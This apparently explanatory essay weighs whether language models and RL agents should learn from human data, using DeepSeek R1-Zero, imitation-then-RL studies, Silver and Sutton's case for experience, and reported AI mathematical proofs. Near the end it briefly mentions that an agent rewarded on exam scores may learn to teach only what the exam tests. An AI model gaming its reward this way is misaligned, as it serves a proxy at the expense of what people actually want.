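The closest language-model counterpart to AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero is a pair of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Both started from the same pretrained model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL straight away, but first trained R1 to imitate a few thousand worked examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says DeepSeek skipped the examples for R1-Zero because human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores, which is a version of the ceiling claim.

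### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and had been trained to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek gave it a short instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer. DeepSeek then applied GRPO to problems in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and the model generated 16 answers to each problem. Each answer received one reward for being correct and another for following the required layout. Neither reward depended on how the model reasoned.

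DeepSeek used a weak KL penalty and replaced its reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. DeepNash also updated its reference policy during training.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero trained without tree search. DeepSeek tried tree search, but text has a far larger search space than a board game, and the team struggled to train a value model that could guide the search. R1-Zero could therefore learn only from complete answers it happened to generate, which made it more dependent on its starting policy than AlphaGo Zero was.

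Over 10,400 steps the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its first-try accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that the model developed reflection by itself. "Wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit probably explains part of these late changes.

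### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 went through a longer process.

1. R1-Zero answered thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.
2. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned to imitate these examples, which produced a model called Dev1.
3. RL on reasoning problems turned Dev1 into Dev2. This stage added a reward for keeping to one language.
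4. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the RL-trained model and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned to imitate all of these, which produced Dev3.
5. A second stage of RL, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, produced R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
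| Chinese school olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Competitive programming rating (Codeforces) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

R1-Zero and Dev2 were at comparable stages, since each had been through RL once. R1-Zero was better at mathematics and science, and Dev2 was better at programming and following instructions. R1-Zero's lead on AIME was only about one problem out of 30, but its lead on the Chinese olympiad was large, and even the finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero there.

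This looks like modest support for the ceiling claim in mathematics, but several other differences could explain the result. R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU-hours. All of R1's training took 41,000, and creating its examples took another 5,000. R1-Zero could also write longer answers late in training, and only Dev2 had the language reward.

A more basic problem is that the examples came from R1-Zero, and people mainly changed their style. Without any RL of its own, Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME, about 70% of the way from the starting model's score to R1-Zero's. The examples evidently passed on much of what R1-Zero had learned by RL, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if R1 had started from solutions that people wrote.

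### When worked examples raise the final score

Smaller experiments can control more variables, although most of their examples also come from stronger AI models. Their results depend heavily on the starting model. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to write formal descriptions of business processes. A Llama model needed imitation first, because without it, its attempts were all so poor that ranking them gave RL only noise to learn from. A Qwen model could already produce nearly the right format, and its descriptions captured the meaning better without imitation (0.601) than with it (0.567).

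Kang and colleagues found a similar contrast. More worked examples improved a Mistral model's score both before and after RL. They also greatly improved a Qwen3 model's score before RL but didn't change its score after RL.

Some of the published evidence against imitation came from faulty software. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several studies arguing that imitation followed by RL may do worse than RL directly from the base model. Two of these studies introduced LUFFY and SRFT, methods that mix imitation and RL from the start. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) showed that both studies had compared their methods with badly trained imitators. In LUFFY's case, a bug made training ignore most of each batch. Fixing this bug and a smaller one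 raised an imitator's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. SRFT's imitator was trained with poorly chosen settings.

With the bugs fixed, imitation followed by RL scored 57.0 on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method. With Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen much less mathematics in pretraining, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. After imitation, the Llama model earned about 60% of the available reward at the start of RL, while the mixed methods started near zero, which supports the scaffold claim in a pretrained model.

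The content of the examples also matters. In *ASTER* (2026), a model learned to use software tools while reasoning. A curated set of 45,000 examples helped it most, but sets in which the tools appeared only briefly could leave it no better after RL than a model that had seen no examples. It learned from those sets to use tools for little more than shallow checks. Kang and colleagues likewise found that training on short solutions raised scores faster than training on varied ones before RL, but often led to worse scores afterwards.

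*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for using many examples. It used up to 889,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to train Qwen2.5-7B. RL alone quickly reached about 71.5 points on six mathematics tests, and a fitted curve put its eventual limit at 74.3. Imitation alone improved more slowly but reached 76.9, and RL then raised the score further. The best time to switch from imitation to RL was when the loss on unseen examples had levelled off or just begun to rise. The comparison was unequal, because imitation used complete solutions by a much stronger model. It shows that RL starting from a 7-billion-parameter model may not rediscover what a stronger model can teach it.

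Other studies found that smaller amounts of imitation worked best:

- *SPEAR* (2026) divided a set of mathematics problems between imitation and RL, and got the best result with 30% for imitation. A larger share also left fewer problems for RL, so too much imitation may not be the only reason for the decline.
- *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to find security flaws in software. Skipping imitation made the final model much worse, but five passes over the examples suppressed exploration that three passes had allowed.
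- *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) compared one to five passes for a model that navigates screens. The version with one pass began RL with lower rewards and ended with the highest.

Most of the clear damage comes from repeating the same examples, so these results can fit with those of Ding and colleagues, who used a very large number of different solutions.

### Effects on diversity

Worked examples can widen the range of problems a model can solve if they contain methods the model rarely uses. Yue and colleagues saw this when a model imitated DeepSeek-R1, and *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites a study in which imitation increased the number of distinct correct lines of reasoning.

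Examples can also narrow that range. *POPE* (2026) tested imitation before RL on problems that a model almost never solved. The model's entropy collapsed, and it solved fewer hard problems than a model that instead received part of a solution as a hint during RL. The collapse occurred even when the model imitated short extracts from expert solutions that it had completed in its own way. The hints could show the model where to begin without training it to reproduce a particular text.

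Gentler forms of imitation seem to avoid some of this damage. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that left a model with higher entropy. The model improved slowly at the start of RL but eventually overtook one trained with ordinary imitation. So the narrowing depends at least partly on how the model imitates the examples.

### Effects on readability

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek attributes the switching to pretraining data that was mostly in those two languages. A reward for correct answers does not discourage language mixing if it works equally well.

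DeepSeek's language reward was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In one test, a 7-billion-weight model first imitated readable examples and then went through RL. Without the reward, it gradually mixed languages more. With the reward, its language stayed consistent, its mathematics scores were about the same and its programming scores fell slightly. Examples alone were therefore not enough to keep the reasoning readable.

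RL can also make reasoning too short to be informative. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained small models to combine several proposed answers into one. Models trained by imitation tended to write more readable reasoning, while those trained with RL often wrote very little. RL was still more accurate for the two larger models, but imitation was slightly better for the smallest.

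Readable reasoning can also mislead people. R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero because DeepSeek chose examples written in the first person, which users find more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may invite unwarranted trust and says the style mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices.

### What "Zero" leaves in place

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a model trained on web pages and e-books, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says that this exposure let the model propose plausible solutions from which RL could select. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, wrongly says that DeepSeek trained R1 by RL from a randomly initialised model, a mistake that the name "Zero" makes easy.

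Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models. To test whether R1-Zero had picked up its reasoning from such text, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The RL-trained model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. RL can therefore improve reasoning without examples from earlier reasoning models, but this model too had learned from human mathematics.

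The quality of pretraining strongly affects what RL achieves. DeepSeek's first attempts at RL, with models of 7 and 16 billion weights, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) tested additional pretraining on a model that writes long texts. The extra pretraining raised the model's score after RL from 1221 to 1447, but its score after imitation learning rose only from 964 to 971.

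### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero also relied on collections of problems with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed these by having a pretrained model write its own programming problems and then solve them. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the input 3 gives 7. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the answers.

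The model earns a reward for solving problems and another for proposing useful ones. If it solves a proposed problem in a share r̄ of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is

1 − r̄ if r̄ is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r̄ is exactly 0 or 1

A problem the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one it solves seven times gets 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest problems the model can still sometimes solve, although Zhao, Wu and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty.

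On average, the resulting model scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and programming than earlier models that had gone straight to RL on human-curated problems. One 7-billion-weight model gained 10.9 points in mathematics by practising on its own programming problems. A version specialised in code gained 15.2 points, moving from 3.6 points behind to 0.7 ahead, so pretraining still influenced how much the model gained. Neither version practised mathematics problems, so much of the improvement probably came from better use of what they had learned in pretraining.

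### Language models without human text

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to pretraining by having a model reason about which token comes next in a text and rewarding it for correct predictions. This improved its predictions, but the correct answers still came from existing text.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) applied RL to a randomly initialised language model, rewarding it for communicating successfully in a summarisation game. To make RL more stable, the study first trained the model to predict words for several passes, and then alternated between prediction and the game. The reward did not rise in any of four runs, and the models soon produced nonsense, so this small amount of training on text was evidently not enough to get RL started. The agents in *ZeroHero* (2026), which have 5 to 50 million weights, are also randomly initialised,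 but they imitate recorded demonstrations before RL.

Another approach replaces some human text with patterns from a computer program. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids in which each cell holds one of ten symbols. A small random neural network repeatedly updates every cell based on its neighbours. Each sequence of grids follows a different rule, so to predict the next grid, a model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

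Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million tokens of these patterns before ordinary pretraining. This improved the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, by up to about 6% in most tests. It also raised the share of school maths problems that a model could solve within 32 tries from 36.6% to 37.9%. The patterns worked better than an equally long first stage of human text. However, all the models later trained on billions of tokens of human text or code.

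Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4% improvement from training on synthetic patterns, but it depended on the models' random starting values. When the numbers representing each token started smaller, the model trained without synthetic patterns caught up. They also found that restarting the optimiser between two stages of human text made the result worse. Earlier studies had restarted it in their comparisons, which may have made human text look less useful than it was.

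Synthetic patterns helped when Stern and colleagues added them to only 50 or 100 million tokens of human text, but the benefit had disappeared by one billion. With the same computing budget, synthetic patterns never improved text prediction more than human text did, even when the researchers had only 100 million tokens of human text and had to train on them repeatedly. The models also forgot what they had learned from the patterns once they began training on human text.

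## The case for learning without human data, and the replies

The experiments so far have not produced a capable language model without human text. David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) nevertheless argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI should depend much less on human data. Their paper is the best-known version of the argument. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern RL.

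### The argument for experience

Their case rests on three premises:

- Imitating people reproduces many human abilities at a competent level, but it "has not and likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas.
- Useful human data is running out. AI developers have used, or soon will use, most of the sources that could still improve a strong system.
- Some valuable knowledge, such as theorems nobody has proved and technologies nobody has invented, is not in any human data.

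They conclude that further progress needs data that improves as the agent does. A fixed method of generating synthetic examples would soon fall behind a learner that keeps improving. An agent's own experience, meaning its actions and their results, does not have this problem.

Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on human judgement. Suppose a health agent can recommend a familiar exercise plan that improves fitness by 5% or an unusual one that improves it by 8%. An expert reads both plans and rates the familiar one 7 out of 10 and the unusual one 4. RL on these ratings will teach the agent to recommend the familiar plan, however often it tries the other, while RL on measured fitness will teach it to recommend the unusual one. Silver and Sutton call the limit set by human ratings an "impenetrable ceiling". This limit comes from the reward, so it would hold back an agent that started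 from random weights just as much.

They have a similar worry about human ways of thinking. They write that an agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world, and an agent that can't do so will repeat the errors of its time.

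None of this rules out human data. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by RL, so human proofs made up about 0.1% of the total. It also contained a pretrained language model, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. AlphaProof is therefore more like AlphaGo Master, which also started from human data, than AlphaGo Zero.

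Silver and Sutton would also let people set the goals. They propose a neural network that turns a user's request into a reward built from measurable signals. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would then adjust over time according to how satisfied the user is. They accept human feedback on actual results, such as how a cake tasted, but not predictions of results, such as an expert's opinion of the recipe. They argue that experience should become the main source of learning, with a small amount of human data to direct it.

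### Sutton on novelty and discovery

Sutton made a more general argument in a recorded talk from June 2026, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. He thinks an AI system that has only learned to imitate examples does not produce work that is both novel and good, because any quality comes from the data and any novelty comes from random sampling.

For Sutton, discovery takes three steps: trying many things (variation), finding out which ones work (evaluation), and keeping those (selective retention). A model trained only by imitation can produce variation but has no way to evaluate it. Suppose each attempt it makes at an open problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a correct proof. 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of including at least one correct proof, but without a way to check them, no one could pick it out from the thousands of wrong ones.

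Sutton's claim that the output is never both novel and good is too strong. Abreu and colleagues' model combined facts known to different experts into new, correct answers, through generalisation rather than chance. But the model could not distinguish these answers from its wrong ones, so the part of the argument about evaluation still holds.

The argument also doesn't apply to most of the language models discussed here. Sutton exempts language models that developers have augmented beyond supervised learning, and he lists AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, among the systems that have made real discoveries. RL with checkable rewards includes all three of his steps, as sampling, grading and reinforcement. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* gives the same reading of his argument, and adds that it is an open question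 how far this works outside programming, games and other tasks with clear tests.

His account even leaves a role for human data. He says variation is always "partly informed and partly blind", because a good scientist does not choose theories at random. A human prior can inform the variation, as it did in AlphaGo's search. But a prior that informs it too strongly leaves little to discover, which is the problem of entropy collapse.

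### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that takes a stricter line on human data than his essay with Sutton. Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia, a venture capital firm that co-led the company's first funding round. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they describe the company's method as RL without pretraining, imitation or human data. They expect its "superlearner" to discover everything from basic motor skills to new branches of mathematics through its own experience, and to rediscover language along the way.

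Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Its agents will learn inside simulated worlds. The company still had no product in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, so its method has no results yet to compare with those of pretrained models. Three of the new cofounders worked on AlphaStar, the clearest case in games of a system that failed without human data.

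Huang and Lin cite AlphaGo Zero to support learning without human data. They write that removing human pretraining raised the system's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. Those are the ratings of AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Master, which started from human data, had already closed most of that gap.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. He wrote at the time that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. The founders want an agent that never stops learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

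The plan builds on a design that Sutton calls OaK, for "options and knowledge". An *option* is a skill that takes many steps, such as walking to a door. The agent starts with only its actions, its observations and a reward. It identifies features of its situation that matter, sets itself the problem of bringing each one about, and learns an option that does so. It also learns where each option leads, so it can plan in large jumps instead of single steps. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton told a conference in Shanghai in July that he can't yet build this, and that artificial general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

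The approach still lacks a network that can keep learning without losing old knowledge or the ability to acquire more. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but Dohare and colleagues tested that method on networks that were tiny compared with one that has a trillion parameters.

The two companies also seem to disagree about simulation. Ineffable's agents depend on simulated worlds, whereas Sutton and Javed argue that the real world is vastly more complex than any simulator. If they are right, an agent that learns everything in a simulator will have to relearn much of it outside. Designers also choose what a simulated world contains, so Marcus's objection to the claim that AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate would apply to Ineffable.

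### What the premises leave open

The premise that imitation limits performance is well supported. Chess networks could outplay the weak players they copied, but networks that copied better players could not outplay them. This limit applies to imitation alone, though, and today's leading language models also learn by RL. The premise is a reason to add RL after pretraining, as developers already do, not to remove pretraining.

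The premise about scarcity has the same gap, because human data can run out without having been harmful. Suppose human text raises a model's success rate on some hard problem from almost zero to one in 1,000. If the text then runs out, it can't raise the rate any further, but RL can still start from one in 1,000. Silver and Sutton write that progress from imitation is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no figures, so it is hard to say how near the limit was in 2025. The Decoder noted when Silver left that many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI think language models can still go much further.

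Their history of science fits starting from human data at least as well as it fits starting at random. Newton studied earlier mathematicians and astronomers before he replaced some of what they believed. In this example, scientists learn what people know, test it, and change what fails. A program that starts from human data and then improves by RL follows roughly the same order.

Some discoveries obviously lie outside human knowledge, but a model trained on human data may still reach some of them by recombining what it learned. An unknown theorem, for example, may have a proof made of known steps in an order that nobody has tried. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model recombined what it knew in this way when it merged familiar rules into new shortcuts. The existence of such discoveries would therefore support a random start only if human data put them out of reach, and as of 2026 there is direct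 evidence on whether it does.

### Proofs that nobody had

The best example comes from a problem called 3-SAT. It asks whether some way of setting n variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each of which involves three variables. One condition might be that A is true, B is true or C is false. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that in the worst case every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least

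2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than 0

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis in October. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would qualify and would need only 1,024 steps for 100 variables, though Anthropic's algorithm may not be that fast. The new algorithm also counts the settings that satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem. A formal version of the result exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

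An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm without human intervention, according to 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026). The Chinese report adds that OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH by its own model on the same day. Because two companies' systems reached the result at about the same time, a single lucky run is unlikely to explain it.

This result is especially relevant to the ceiling claim because hundreds of papers had assumed ETH. A model that learned about the subject from those papers would have encountered the hypothesis mostly as an assumption, yet it found that the hypothesis was false. Silver and Sutton had warned that a system without contact with the physical world would become an "echo chamber" of human knowledge, but in mathematics, at least, a system can test an inherited belief by logic alone.

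In November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about quantum computers from 2008. The theorem shows that when quantum computers answer yes-or-no questions about random data, they can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers for most inputs. The system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and had the proof by the third day, as Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.

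Little is known about how Anthropic trained either model. The abstract of the 3-SAT paper calls its author "an internal research Claude model" and does not describe the training. Claude models are language models, so both almost certainly began by training on a very large amount of human text. They were probably also trained with RL, which Anthropic and its rivals use widely, but it is unclear how much or on which problems. PSI's research system may also have contributed, for example by organising the search or checking intermediate results.

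These proofs refute the strict version of the ceiling claim, that a system which starts from human data can't go beyond what humans already know. Silver and Sutton come close to this version when they write that under RL based on human judgement "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". They would probably count the new proofs as support for their position, because RL with an objective test produced them, and Sutton's exemption for augmented language models also allows him to do so. The proofs are a much bigger problem for the view that a system needs to avoid human data altogether.

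These successes do not refute the weaker version of the claim. Nobody has given a system without human text the same computing power and the same problems, so no one can say whether it would have found more, less or nothing. The successes also do not show whether these models missed theorems because human mathematics led them to look elsewhere. AlphaGo's move 37 left the same question open in Go. DeepMind could investigate it there by building AlphaGo Zero, but no comparable system exists for mathematics.

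### Where Go is a poor guide

The case for learning without human data relies heavily on Go, which is unusually well suited to starting from random play. One program always wins, even when both are untrained, and wins and losses stay balanced because the opponent improves along with the learner.

Text has nothing like this. Suppose that a model chooses among 50,000 tokens at random, and that a question has 1,000 acceptable answers of ten tokens each. The chance of producing one of them is

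1,000 / 50,000^10 ≈ 10^−44

Most useful answers are far longer than ten tokens. Pretraining solves this problem by supplying coverage.

Formal mathematics lies in between. A program that picks only valid steps of logic, as AlphaGo Zero picked only legal moves, always proves something, and it could learn from these proofs without any human examples. But nearly all the theorems would be pointless, and the rules of logic don't determine which ones are worth proving. People chose 3-SAT because many practical problems reduce to it, and they also posed the hypothesis that Claude refuted. Even AlphaProof started with human proofs, and a program that started at random would need some substitute for human taste as well as human technique.

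Many goals outside mathematics exist only in human terms. Silver and Sutton give the example of a user who asks for help learning Spanish, with exam results as the reward. An agent that had never encountered human language could not understand the request. It also could not work out Spanish from first principles, because the meaning of a Spanish word depends on how people use it. The superlearner that Huang and Lin hope will rediscover language would invent a different one. It would then have to learn ours, from people or their writing, to be useful to anyone.

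Silver and Sutton partly anticipate this. They note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. An agent could in principle learn Spanish by talking to Spanish speakers and seeing what happens. The dispute is then less about whether the agent learns from people than whether it does so from recordings of them, which are much easier to obtain, or from the consequences of interacting with them.

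Silver and Sutton also concede that the RL systems of the AlphaGo period never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. They propose building rewards from measurable signals and correcting them with user feedback. The feedback helps only if the user can see the consequences. A user can report how a cake tasted but not whether a diet will prevent heart disease in thirty years, so for the diet the agent would again depend on someone's prediction. Measurable signals can also mislead, since an agent rewarded for exam results may learn to teach only what the exam tests. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the reward will perfectly match what people want.

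Real experience is also slow. DeepMind could simulate years of Go in three days, but an agent that needs 1,000 experiments in sequence to make a discovery, each taking a month, would need 83 years. Silver and Sutton mention drug trials as a case where physical time limits progress, and they think this could slow AI that improves itself. The delay is equally a reason to start from human records, which contain the results of experiments that an agent would otherwise have to wait for.
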